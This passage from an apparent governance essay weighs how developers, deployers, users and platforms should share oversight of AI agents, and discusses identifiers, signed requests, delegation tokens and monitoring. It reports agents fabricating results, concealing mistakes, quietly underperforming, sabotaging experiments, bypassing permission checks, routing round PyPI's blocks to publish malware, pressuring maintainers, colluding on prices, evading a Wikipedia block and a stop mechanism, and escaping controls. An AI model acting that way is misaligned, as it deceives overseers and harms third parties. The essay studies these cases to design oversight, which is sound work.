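The last test is whether a party gains from the agent. The developer earns fees and the firm saves labour, while the maintainers get only extra work. If the maintainers bear the cost of monitoring the agent, the firm has no reason to ask whether it is worth running. Kolt cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley's related principle that people who choose to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences. The test is more useful for deciding who should pay for monitoring than who should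 do it, since a company can profit from an agent and still be badly placed to see what it does.

### Developers first

Lemieux and Abouzeid sort misconduct by agents into eight types and assign duties for preventing each. They divide deployers into organisations that provide the environment an agent works in, such as a company that builds tests for a developer, and operators who run an agent in ordinary use.

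| Conduct | Example from 2026 | Developer | Provider of the environment | Operator | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Crossing a boundary to finish a task | Publishing a malicious package during a hacking test | Primary | Shared primary | – | Shared |
| II. Crossing a boundary as a group | The attack on Hugging Face | Primary | – | – | Shared |
| III. Fabricating results for the person it works for | Inventing nine figures and claiming to have copied them from a chart | Primary | – | – | – |
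| IV. Writing rules for its own later work | Leaving itself instructions to conceal mistakes | Primary | – | – | – |
| V. Quietly doing less than asked | Agents with a shared notebook declining a research task, unnoticed for three days | Primary | – | – | – |
| VI. Intervening against an instruction it objects to | Secretly spoiling an experiment so that it appeared to succeed | Shared | – | – | – |
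| VII. Coercing or deceiving outsiders | The blog post attacking the matplotlib maintainer | Secondary | – | Primary | Shared |
| VIII. Coordinating with other agents | Pricing agents keeping prices high without an agreement | Secondary | Primary | – | – |

The operator also has the primary duty in a case at Anthropic, where an employee's agent started more agents with old instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs. The AI system has no duty in any row because it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. On this view, the developer has a duty to train a model to stop safely when it gets stuck, even though people may describe stopping safely as something the model should do.

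Developers come first because they decide what training rewards, how much a monitor reads and when a test must stop. In the largest incident, the attack on Hugging Face, the handler was not watching. Developers can also change how every agent running on their model behaves. When Anthropic reran its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. No deployer or platform could improve so many agents at once. But 30% is still far too high to do without other watchers.

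The main objection to "developer first" is that nearly all the evidence comes from training and testing. In many of those cases the developer also ran the agent and set its task, so we can't tell from them which of these roles should carry the duty. When an agent in ordinary use attacked the matplotlib maintainer, Lemieux and Abouzeid gave the operator the primary duty. For a five-person firm with an agent on a code host, their allocation therefore supports "developer first" less strongly than the table suggests.

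Assigning duties by type of conduct also causes a practical problem. The agent in the running example proposes changes outside its task, which resembles type I, and presses maintainers to accept them, which may become type VII. The developer has the primary duty for one and the operator for the other, so somebody would have to classify the conduct before knowing who should stop it. Type I has three responsible parties, each of whom could wait for the others. For type VI, the table lists the developer's duty as shared but doesn't name the other party, and it omits users entirely.

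### Deployers or users first

The case for putting deployers first comes from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The agent usually knows more about its own work than the principal does, so the principal relies on incentives, monitoring and penalties. In the running example, the principal is the firm, which chose to delegate, knows what it wanted done and can end the arrangement. The developer and the code host don't know whether the firm wanted its agent to write to strangers.

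A duty on deployers to supervise their AI agents would also remove an incentive to leave them unsupervised. Kolt quotes a warning by the philosopher Matthew Oliver about applying the ordinary law of agency to AI without changes. Under that law, a principal is less likely to be liable the more independently the agent works, so a deployer could escape liability by failing to control its agent. A deployer with a duty to supervise couldn't use that failure as an excuse.

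Kolt also raises the best objections. People often hire an agent because they lack its skills, so they can't judge its work. Monitoring an AI agent is hard if it acts faster than a person can read, and for some tasks, such as business decisions, nobody may be able to tell at the time whether the agent chose well. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom he cites, point out that it is circular to use humans to check systems designed to outperform them. A second AI agent could do the monitoring, but it would have similar weaknesses, and people who trusted it might check even less themselves. Incentives, another standard remedy, work better on a human employee tempted to act selfishly than on an AI agent that is bad at an unfamiliar task.

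He therefore wants developers, deployers and users all held accountable, and doesn't rank deployers or users first. His objections are weaker against limits that a deployer sets in advance than against constant supervision. The engineer can't read everything her agent writes, but she can block it from writing to other people's projects, which takes no special skill.

Giving users the main responsibility for oversight is harder to defend, except where the user is also the deployer. Someone who asks a shopping agent to buy a birthday present benefits from it, but the company behind the product chose the agent's tools and decided what the approval screen shows. The user can reasonably be expected to say what she wants, read a clear warning before a large purchase, and stop the agent when she sees something wrong, but she cannot watch what it does on sites she never visits.

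### Blame without control

When the duty falls on a person like this, she can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compared the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest worker instead protects the technology and its makers, because she takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control.

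One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed whether the signal to close a valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and operators who didn't know this made the accident worse. She argued that the blame fell heavily on them, although the control room's design had misled them.

Approval prompts can put a software engineer in the same position. Suppose her manager requires her to approve each of the agent's 200 daily actions. If one of them does harm, her approval will be in the log. But only about 14% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command planted among their prompts. Her approval would do little to prevent the harm, but it would let the firm blame her.

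It is still worth naming people, because Felson's ordering suggests that people do more when a task is assigned to them, but they also need the means to do it. The engineer needs working hours for the task, a way to see what each action will do, and permission to pause the agent without asking her manager. If the firm won't provide these, the duty should stay with whoever made that decision.

### Platforms first

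Most places have little or no crime, and a few have a great deal. *Place management theory*, a part of routine activity theory, attributes this to how the people who own and run places do their job. *Place Managers and Crime Places*, an overview of the theory, describes that job as organising space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. It finds considerable evidence that managers can turn high-crime places into low-crime ones. Crime sometimes moves elsewhere as a result, but this is far from inevitable, and nearby places can become safer too. The theory also covers websites and servers.

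Eck, Linning and Herold (2023), in *Place Management and Crime*, trace a manager's power to property rights. This makes the theory attractive for overseeing agents, because a code host can hold proposals from new accounts in a queue, or close an account that breaks its rules, without knowing who runs the agent or which model it uses. The same measures work against an anonymous deployer with an open-weight model, whom no developer can cut off.

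A platform can also set one rule for all agents. Libera.Chat, a chat network used by many open-source software projects, reaffirmed at its July 2026 meeting that agent software that can in theory "wander" should be banned. The reason given in Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) was that agents had already caused trouble for the people who administered them. Under such a ban, someone still has to recognise undeclared agents, but staff no longer have to judge whether each agent is behaving well.

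Platforms and the owners of the targets had some of the easiest opportunities to prevent the 2026 incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid identify three places to intervene: PyPI's list of blocked email domains, identity checks at the code host GitHub, and a server on which an Australian health agency tested its website. The agent that published malware on PyPI needed an email address to register. To get one, it looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI could have closed that route with almost no effort by blocking one more domain, though the agent might have found another route.

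The activity might well have moved elsewhere, because agents can move on very quickly. When a security service blocked an agent's download from the Australian agency's main site, the agent fetched the same public file from the test server. The reassuring findings about displacement come from studies of people, for whom finding a new place takes effort. Much of that research also examined what happened when police intervened with place managers, so it is weaker evidence about managers whom nobody is pressing to act.

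The strongest objection to platform duties is that they burden the wrong people. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) covers an October 2026 disclosure by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, about OpenAI's agents. On Wikimedia's sites, the agents edited the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it, and tried unsuccessfully to break into a note-taking service. They also made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia found no sign that data had been compromised.

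Wikimedia's staff investigated only after reading reports of similar activity elsewhere, about five months after the outage. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, complained of the effort needed to work out who was responsible and said that the burden was falling on everyone except the AI companies. At a minimum, she wanted site owners to be able to identify agents easily so that they could choose how to deal with them. Many platforms, unlike Wikimedia, have no professional engineers. According to Fortune (2026), agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

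Wikimedia and the teacher were victims as well as place managers. A simple reading of Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider principle could still assign them the duty, since it applies to victims as much as to those who injure them. Lemieux and Abouzeid reject that step. A victim's ability to prevent harm shows where prevention is feasible, but a duty also requires proportionality, resources and an independent legal or contractual obligation. A householder who could have fitted a better lock doesn't owe the burglar's other victims that lock. The maintainer in the running example can close an unwanted change in seconds, but that doesn't justify the firm leaving its agent unsupervised.

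This protects a large code host less than it protects the maintainer. The host charges for its services, sets the terms on which agents may enter and sees patterns nobody else can. It has good reason to accept some duties even where it is also a victim.

### Sharing the duty

Making everyone responsible is appealing because every arrangement leaves something out. The legal scholar Miriam Buiten, whom Kolt cites, argues that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system. The best argument for sharing the duty of prevention is that different overseers, such as the engineer and the code host, can catch different problems.

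Sharing oversight can diffuse responsibility. Suppose one person assigned to oversee an agent has a 60% chance of stopping a harmful change, while each of four people without an assignment has a 15% chance. If the four act independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.85⁴, or about 52%, which leaves a 48% chance that at least one succeeds. If all four depend on the same signal, such as one automated alert that works 15% of the time, they succeed or fail together, and their combined chance stays at 15%.

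| Arrangement (all numbers illustrative) | Chance that somebody stops the harm |
|---|---|
| One named watcher at 60% | 60% |
| The same watcher, working five days out of seven | 43% |
| Four unassigned watchers at 15%, independent | 48% |
| Four unassigned watchers at 15%, all relying on one signal | 15% |
| One named watcher, and a backup who stops half of what she misses | 80% |

A group can do better than the named watcher. Six independent watchers at 15% each would together reach 62%, slightly more than she does. If nobody covers her weekends, she also does worse than the group of four, assuming that harm is equally likely on any day. A duty should therefore belong to a post that somebody always fills, even if one person usually holds it.

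Naming a watcher also doesn't guarantee 60%. Yan's participants came close to that figure, but Anthropic's testers fell far short of it, even though each was the only person answering. In conditions as poor as theirs, one named watcher would do worse than the four independent people in the table.

If a firm's engineer stops 60% of harmful changes and a backup stops half of the rest, together they stop 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). This works only if the backup has its own way of noticing problems. If the backup is a code host that acts only on the firm's reports, it will miss everything the engineer misses, and the total will stay at 60%. If the host looks for accounts that approach many projects in an afternoon, it can catch changes the engineer never knew about.

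### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has had automated editors, or bots, since 2002, and its volunteers have developed rules for who must do what, and when. The bot policy requires approval for each task before a bot starts it, except for small tests and work on the operator's own pages. The operator describes the task and shows that other editors want it done. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with technical experience, usually allow a short trial before approving the task, and people check the bot's edits during the trial.

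An approved Wikipedia bot edits from its own account, which must make clear that it is automated and identify the operator's account. The operator must answer complaints and repair any damage. Bots normally make no more than twenty edits a minute, and those on trial must work slowly enough for people to review their edits. Unsupervised bots generally may not even correct spelling, because what counts as a mistake depends on context. By that standard, a human would need to check almost anything a language model writes on Wikipedia.

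If a bot causes serious trouble, an editor first tries the stop button that many bots have on their page, then talks to the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor asks an administrator for a block. Any administrator may also block an unapproved bot without prior discussion. The operator is thus responsible first, but administrators can step in without the operator's cooperation. The policy also treats disruptive high-speed editing the same way whether software or a person is responsible, which avoids arguments about who is really a bot.

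An AI agent tested this arrangement in March 2026, when an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. Gizmodo reports that the agent chose the articles itself and made its changes without human approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing on 6 March, and the agent then disclosed that it ran on Anthropic's Claude. One editor posted a string of characters meant to make Claude stop by triggering its safety features, and another blocked the account.

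The agent fell silent for some days. A blocked account can usually still edit its own discussion page, and when an editor asked there what the agent's purpose had been, it answered at length. It later tried to file a complaint against an editor who had used the string a second time. The string had failed that time, and the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two uses. Gizmodo reports only that the string didn't work. Wikipedia then removed the agent's access to the discussion page, and the agent continued its complaints on a blog and on Moltbook. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one of its posts, which defended the articles as its own choice and its sources as verifiable.

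The first duty was not met, as the operator seems to have removed a means of stopping the agent. The backup worked because administrators could stop the agent's edits without knowing who ran it. Like any place manager, however, they had power only over their own site.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used home internet connections to disguise its location. Wikipedia blocked this account too. Both cases were fairly easy to spot, and nobody knows how many agents editors have missed. In a discussion about AI agents, some editors argued that the existing rules on bot-like editing covered them. Others replied that an agent can edit at a human pace and so escape rules written for fast, busy bots. Approvers may never learn of an operator who doesn't ask for approval.

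Wikipedia editors responded with a rule about content. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that the new guideline bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles, whereas the old one barred only articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026), for translation. Volunteers who enforce the rule have to recognise machine writing, but they don't have to find out whether a person or an agent posted it.

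Neither rule would have helped much with the traffic that Wikimedia disclosed in October, because reading pages and sending queries requires no editing account. Size is another limit, since a large code host couldn't ask volunteers to approve every task of every agent. It could instead let agents work freely in their deployers' own projects and require approval only when they approach other people's projects. The firm's agent would then have needed permission at the point where the trouble began.

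### A first and a backup duty for each party

Wikipedia looks first to an agent's operator, or deployer, and then to the site's administrators. That order suits most cases in which a single agent causes harm in a shared space. The deployer has the most control over the agent, knows what it asked the agent to do, benefits from its work and can often prevent harm with little effort. The platform can observe the agent's conduct independently and act when the deployer doesn't. The developer should act first on problems that recur across many deployers' agents, since it can correct them all at once.

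| Party | First duty | Backup duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train and test the model against known kinds of misconduct, supply safe defaults, and watch its own tests | For a hosted model, suspend an agent's access if the deployer doesn't stop it |
| Deployer | Set narrow permissions, name a watcher with cover, stop the agent and repair damage | Check what a user has asked for if the agent is about to affect outsiders |
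| User | State the task and its limits, and review the few high-stakes actions that the product explains clearly | Stop the task and tell the deployer if something looks wrong |
| Platform | Decide what agents may do in the space, and look for patterns across accounts | Suspend an agent whose deployer is anonymous, absent or unwilling |
| Affected party | None towards other people's agents | None, though a report from her should be easy to make |

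A party with two roles has the duties of both. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in its own tests, and the engineer is a user who also acts for the deployer. A maintainer keeps whatever responsibility she already had for her project, including deciding which code to accept, but she doesn't become responsible for the firm's agent just because it wrote to her.

For the unwanted changes in the running example, the engineer has the first duty and the code host has the backup duty. On the illustrative numbers, the two stop 80% of the harm if the host looks for patterns on its own. Unlike any arrangement that depends on the developer, this one still works if the firm switches to an open-weight model. It fails if the firm goes out of business and leaves the agent running, because only the code host is left and it has to treat its backup duty as the first duty.

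On a site like the teacher's chemistry wiki, the platform's duties have to be limited to what one person can do, such as requiring approval for edits by new accounts. The developer then becomes the backup, if the model is hosted and the teacher can find out who developed it. If the model has open weights and its deployer is anonymous, the site may have no backup.

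## Making agents identifiable and their actions traceable

A platform or affected party that wants to do more than block an agent has to know that the agent is present, who is responsible for it, what it is allowed to do, and what it did. For example, a teacher who runs a chemistry wiki can't complain to an anonymous deployer, and a code host can't ask a developer to suspend an agent without knowing whose model the agent uses.

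In the running example, a maintainer may spend an hour coaching an agent that she mistakes for an eager newcomer. Without a record of what the agent did, nobody can track down the changes that less careful maintainers accepted.

### Identifiers, agent cards and logs

Several later proposals build on *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024). Besides live monitoring, the paper proposes agent identifiers and activity logs. An agent identifier marks an agent's output to show that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in the header of a request to a web service. The deployer can attach it because the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through the deployer's systems. The identifier can be readable by only some parties. For example, a bank might see the identifier on a payment while the shop does not.

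An identifier can point to an agent card, a document that describes the agent. The card might list test results and past incidents for the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people and companies behind it. Chan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a regulator who hears from third parties that an agent is running financial scams. The regulator takes the identifier from one of the transactions, looks up the card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. This process starts only after someone has noticed and reported the scam.

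Activity logs record what an agent received and what it did. Some harms are discovered long after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to outlast it. Investigators may also have to combine several logs if one agent started others or continued another's work.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates identity from the other information an identifier might carry. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver without having to publish the driver's name. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, so a platform that could identify only the model would have to block all of them to stop one. An ID could also link helper agents to the agent that started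 them.

The paper also proposes certification, in which someone vouches for a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use. It cites the precedent of TrustARC, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than the uncertified ones, perhaps because less trustworthy sites were keener to get certified. Platforms that relied on certificates for agents would need a way to check the certifiers.

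### Permissions that a service can check

An identifier alone doesn't show what an agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to add this information by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Their scheme uses three tokens, which are small files that a computer can verify:

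- The user's ID token shows who the user is. An identity provider, such as Google, checks this and signs the token.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user registers the agent with the identity provider, or the company that supplies the agent does so in the background.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, sets limits and says when the permission expires.

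When the agent sends a service a request, the service checks that the three tokens are genuine and belong together, and that the request is within the limits. The engineer in the running example could sign a token that lets her agent propose changes only to the firm's own project. The code host would then refuse the agent's first proposal to any other project, without a maintainer having to notice it.

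This works best for limits on resources, such as projects, folders or databases, because software can check a request against a list. A limit on tasks, such as "only fix bugs", needs interpretation. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate the user's plain instructions into a list of permitted resources for the user to review. They acknowledge that users may miss mistakes in the translation and tire of approving requests. The engineer might also approve a broad permission because it sounds sensible, such as "help the projects we depend on", which would allow the unwanted changes.

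*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that such records support decisions about access, but that services have to enforce the limits. It also describes credentials that an agent can pass on to a helper only with the same permissions or fewer.

### Signed web requests

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by their internet address or the name they give. Anyone can copy a name, and it may be hard to tell who is using an address on rented computers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes an alternative known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

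In Web Bot Auth, the agent's provider signs each of the agent's requests with a private key that only the provider holds, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Each request also carries an expiry time and the web address of the public key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can recognise the signer on later visits, even from a different computer, and can slow down or block its requests.

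A valid signature proves only that someone holding the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major say that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the content sent to it, so it would not prove that the firm's agent wrote a particular code change. The agent can also sign a digital fingerprint of the content, and a code host that wants to trace changes should ask agents to do so.

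The signature may not identify the firm either. If the firm rents its agent from a company that signs requests for thousands of customers with one key, the code host learns only the company's address. The draft recommends that providers use separate keys for agents they want websites to tell apart. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, would let a signer publish its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

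| Proposal | Signed content | Signer | Recipient's check | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier with a card | Depends on the design | Usually the deployer | Looks up the card | Whether the card is accurate |
| Authenticated delegation | The user's identity and the agent's permission | The identity provider and the user | The tokens match and cover the request | Whether the permission is what the user meant |
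| Web Bot Auth | The website's name, the signer's address and an expiry time | Whoever holds the provider's key | The signature matches the published key | Who operates the agent, and why |

### How much is in use

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. It also found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related items it looked for. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the Index could not determine whether many business agents have any monitoring of individual runs, so a deployer may be unable to tell a platform what its agent did on a given day.

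These findings come from public information and correspondence with companies. Only 23% of the companies responded, so some agents may have undocumented ways of identifying themselves. The AI Agent Index also reports that agents that browse the web give users few chances to intervene during a task. These agents are also the most likely to visit other people's websites. Developers could make progress quickly if they wanted to, because nearly all 30 agents depend on just three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

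Standards are also unfinished. On 1 September 2026, Meunier and Major's document was still a working-group draft. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no technical standard that covers a whole delegation. Payment companies and AI developers have gone further, perhaps because a shop that sells to an unauthorised agent can lose money. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which a user's signed authorisation applies only to a specific transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to shops. Both protocols are designed for purchases, so neither would help the maintainer, whom nobody pays.

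### A simulated town with signed records

Even a complete record of who did what may not change how agents behave. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested this in a simulated town of ten agents that could talk, work, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. All ten ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier version had produced extreme violence in a similar simulation by the company Emergence AI. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the town 79 times in four studies.

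In the first study, towns with neither signatures nor enforcement averaged 12.3 crimes per run. Towns that kept a signed record of every action, but still had no enforcement, averaged 8.7. The difference means little, because individual runs without signatures ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. In a third group, software checked each signed action against a list of forbidden acts and refused any that matched. These towns had no crimes, although agents attempted 87.

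The next two studies compared refusal with punishment. Agents could report a crime, and the offender was penalized if the report was proven. The proof came from witnesses in some towns and from the signed record in others. The table gives total crimes over five runs of each arrangement. Runs lasted three simulated days in the second study and two in the third, so the columns are not directly comparable.

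| Arrangement | Second study: reports only at the police station | Third study: reports from anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | – |
| Punishment, witness evidence | 267 | 154 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 118 |
| Refusal in advance | 0 | – |

In the second study, punishment was rare because few agents walked to the police station to report crimes. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record then proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. The researchers had largely built this gap into the simulation. Witness reports succeeded at random, at rates taken from Australian police statistics, while the signed record proved every report that matched a real crime. The researchers also built in the zeros for refusal by making those crimes impossible in the software.

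Anchor, an agent instructed to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 penalties, but it didn't stop. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also attacked the agents that reported them. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes in the towns with signed evidence and 28 in those with witness evidence. However, their instructions also said that a reported crime would always be proven, so this statement may have mattered more than the signed evidence itself.

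Offenders could also expect to gain influence from intimidation. Each act earned 80 points, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record (0.33 × 210) and about 34 with witnesses, who proved intimidation 48.6% of the time. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidation (80 ÷ 210) for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

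In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town's log and enforced its rules. When that organisation was honest, no crimes took place. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 false reports it made against innocent agents. In another version, each organisation checked every action for itself, and the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. Only one organisation cheated, so the study didn't test what happens when two collude.

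Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a record system of their own design that the agents had no way to attack, and nearly all the crime came from one agent with unusual instructions. Their results still support distinguishing acts that software can recognise from those it can't. A code host can refuse a proposal to a project that the agent isn't allowed to contribute to, but it can't block every harmful proposal in advance, because the agent submits harmful and helpful code with the same command. For harmful proposals it can't block, the host has to find and penalise the firm behind the agent instead of the agent itself.

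### What changes in the running example

None of these proposals makes anyone watch, but each can help with other links in the chain.

| | Present | Watches | Notices | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier or signed request | No change | No change | Shows that the visitor is automated and connects its visits | Shows whom to contact or block |
| Delegation token | Software can check a request before it takes effect | No change for people | Shows that a request exceeds the permission | Software can refuse the request |
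| Activity log | Someone can look afterwards | No change | Shows the whole sequence of actions | Supplies evidence for a complaint |

If the agent has an identifier that leads to the firm, the maintainer or the code host can message the engineer, who can then withdraw the permission, search the agent's log for every project it contacted, and warn the people who accepted its changes. Without an identifier, the maintainer can still close the change and report the account, but the engineer learns of the problem only if she happens to check.

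The invented maintainer sees a harmful change in time, reads it properly and recognises it as harmful in 22.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). Suppose she then manages to warn the engineer 30% of the time without an identifier and 60% of the time with one. The identifier raises her chance of both recognising the change and warning the engineer from about 7% to about 14%. If the agent approaches one project after another and their maintainers act independently, the first warning reaches the engineer after an average of about 15 projects without an identifier and about 7 with one. Getting maintainers to read every change properly would help just as much, because it would double the chance of a proper reading from 50% to 100%.

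A narrow delegation token would work better than either, because the code host would refuse the first unwanted proposal. But this would help only if the engineer had anticipated the problem when she set the token's limits.

### Privacy and concentration of power

As people delegate more to agents, records of the agents' actions reveal more about what those people do. South and colleagues warn that the identity provider in their scheme could track a user's agents across services. Chan and colleagues (2025) add that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use IDs to identify valuable targets.

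Most platforms don't need to know the name of an agent's user. The maintainer of a software project, for example, can do without it if messages reach the user and somebody can stop the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name, pass on complaints and disclose it only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An agent could also use a different pseudonym on each service. That would protect the user, but it would make it harder to connect an agent's conduct on a code host with its conduct on a forum. The intermediary would also have to respond to complaints quickly, or the agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

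Identification could also give too much power to whoever decides which identities count. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that if platforms admitted only agents from approved deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if they collected excessive data or served minority languages badly. They suggest starting with voluntary standards and limiting requirements to high-risk tools or larger businesses. Web Bot Auth avoids a central gatekeeper because anyone with a web address can publish a key, but this also lets a blocked deployer return under a new address. A registry that made this harder would need the power that critics fear, so it makes sense to reserve strict registration for uses like payments and accept weaker identities on forums.

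### Unregistered agents and stolen keys

Deployers who mean harm won't identify their agents if they can avoid it, and an agent that can use a website like a person may be mistaken for one. An agent that has escaped its deployer's controls, as OpenAI's did in July, might also bypass the software that signs its requests. A missing signature doesn't show that a request came from such an agent, because most web requests are unsigned.

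Identifiers help more with careless deployers than with malicious ones. The five-person firm has no reason to hide and would probably want to know that its agent is annoying people. A platform can encourage such firms to identify their agents by giving identified agents faster access. It can also hold the first few proposals from any unidentified newcomer for review, which burdens human beginners less than a ban would.

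Someone who steals an agent's private key can sign requests as that agent, and Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke the key immediately. The owner can remove it from the published list of keys, but websites may keep using a saved copy of the list until that copy expires. The example in the Web Bot Auth draft lets websites keep the copy for a day, longer than the afternoon in which the firm's agent approached forty projects. The draft also recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If a signature covers only the required minimum, someone who intercepts it can reuse it on the same website until it expires, even to request a different page.

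*Binding Agent ID* (2025) notes that an ordinary key doesn't prove who is operating an agent or that its code is unaltered. The paper presents a prototype that checks the operator's biometric data and uses a cryptographic proof to show which program is running. This would make a stolen key much less useful, but operators would give up a lot of privacy. It also wouldn't help when text planted on a web page misleads an agent, because both the operator and the program would be genuine. Narrow permissions that expire quickly limit the damage from both stolen keys and misled agents.

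### The cost for small deployers and small sites

A firm of five people can't be expected to run its own identity system. The company that supplies its agent could register the agent automatically. For firms that run their own agents, Chan and colleagues (2024) point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free, automatic certificates for secure connections and helped make such connections common. A similar service could issue agent identifiers, although somebody would have to pay for it. Under the scheme of South and colleagues, firms may still have to authorise an agent separately on each service it uses.

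Small platforms have extra work too, since somebody has to check the signatures. Web Bot Auth lets a proxy, a company whose computers sit between a website and its visitors, do this for many sites at once. The teacher with the chemistry wiki could then set a rule for agents without learning any cryptography. Cloudflare, which employs one of the draft's authors, sells this kind of service. If most small sites relied on a few such companies, those companies would have a large say in which agents could use the web.

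## Setting up monitoring, reporting channels and stop controls

Identifiers and logs can help stop an agent only if a person or program reads them and has the power to act. Whoever sets this up has to decide what and how much to monitor, who receives alerts, how outsiders can report an agent, and who may stop it. These choices depend on one another. For example, a very sensitive monitor is no use to a firm that has nobody to respond to its alerts.

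### What to monitor

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society groups, has proposed real-time failure detection for AI agents. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines this as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a human. No single check catches everything, so some should run before an action, some during it, and some should cover several steps.

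Three factors determine how much monitoring an agent needs. Stakes are the harm a failure could do. Reversibility is how easily someone could undo it: work in a test environment is reversible, while a payment, a deletion or a sent message is not. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. Applied to the five-person firm's agent, the factors might lead to these checks:

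| Action | Stakes | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a bug report in the firm's own project | Low | Mostly, with a correction | Read a sample each week |
| Proposing a change to the firm's own code | Moderate | Yes, until someone accepts it | Review before accepting |
| Proposing a change to another project | Higher, because strangers install that software | Yes, until a maintainer accepts it, but her time is gone | Hold until the engineer approves |
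| Writing to a maintainer | Low for one message, higher for forty | No | Hold, and count messages across projects |

Some checks have to examine several steps together, as the last row shows. Each of the forty messages might be polite and reasonable, so a monitor that checked them one at a time could pass them all.

Partnership on AI describes the problem mainly as agents failing to meet their users' goals. In a shared space, an agent can do what its user wants and still waste other people's time or put them at risk. The stakes should therefore include harm to people who have no agreement with the deployer.

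### How much to monitor

Most deployers may not be able to get this kind of monitoring yet. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that regulators and developers assume it is already available, although no mature system can handle the number and complexity of agents now in use. They are not rejecting monitoring itself, since Srikumar is also the first-named author of the Partnership on AI report.

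Monitoring agents takes storage, computing power and staff time. For a bank whose agents vet new clients, storing and processing a log of every model call and tool use would be impractical, and the records are spread among companies that don't share them. Anthropic's classifiers for spotting policy violations once added 23% to the cost of running a model. People then have to review the alerts. In computer security monitoring centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of staff suffer burnout.

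Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide how much to monitor based on risk, not the engineering budget. Anthropic cut the extra compute its monitoring needed from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share it flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies may log only one in a thousand packets.

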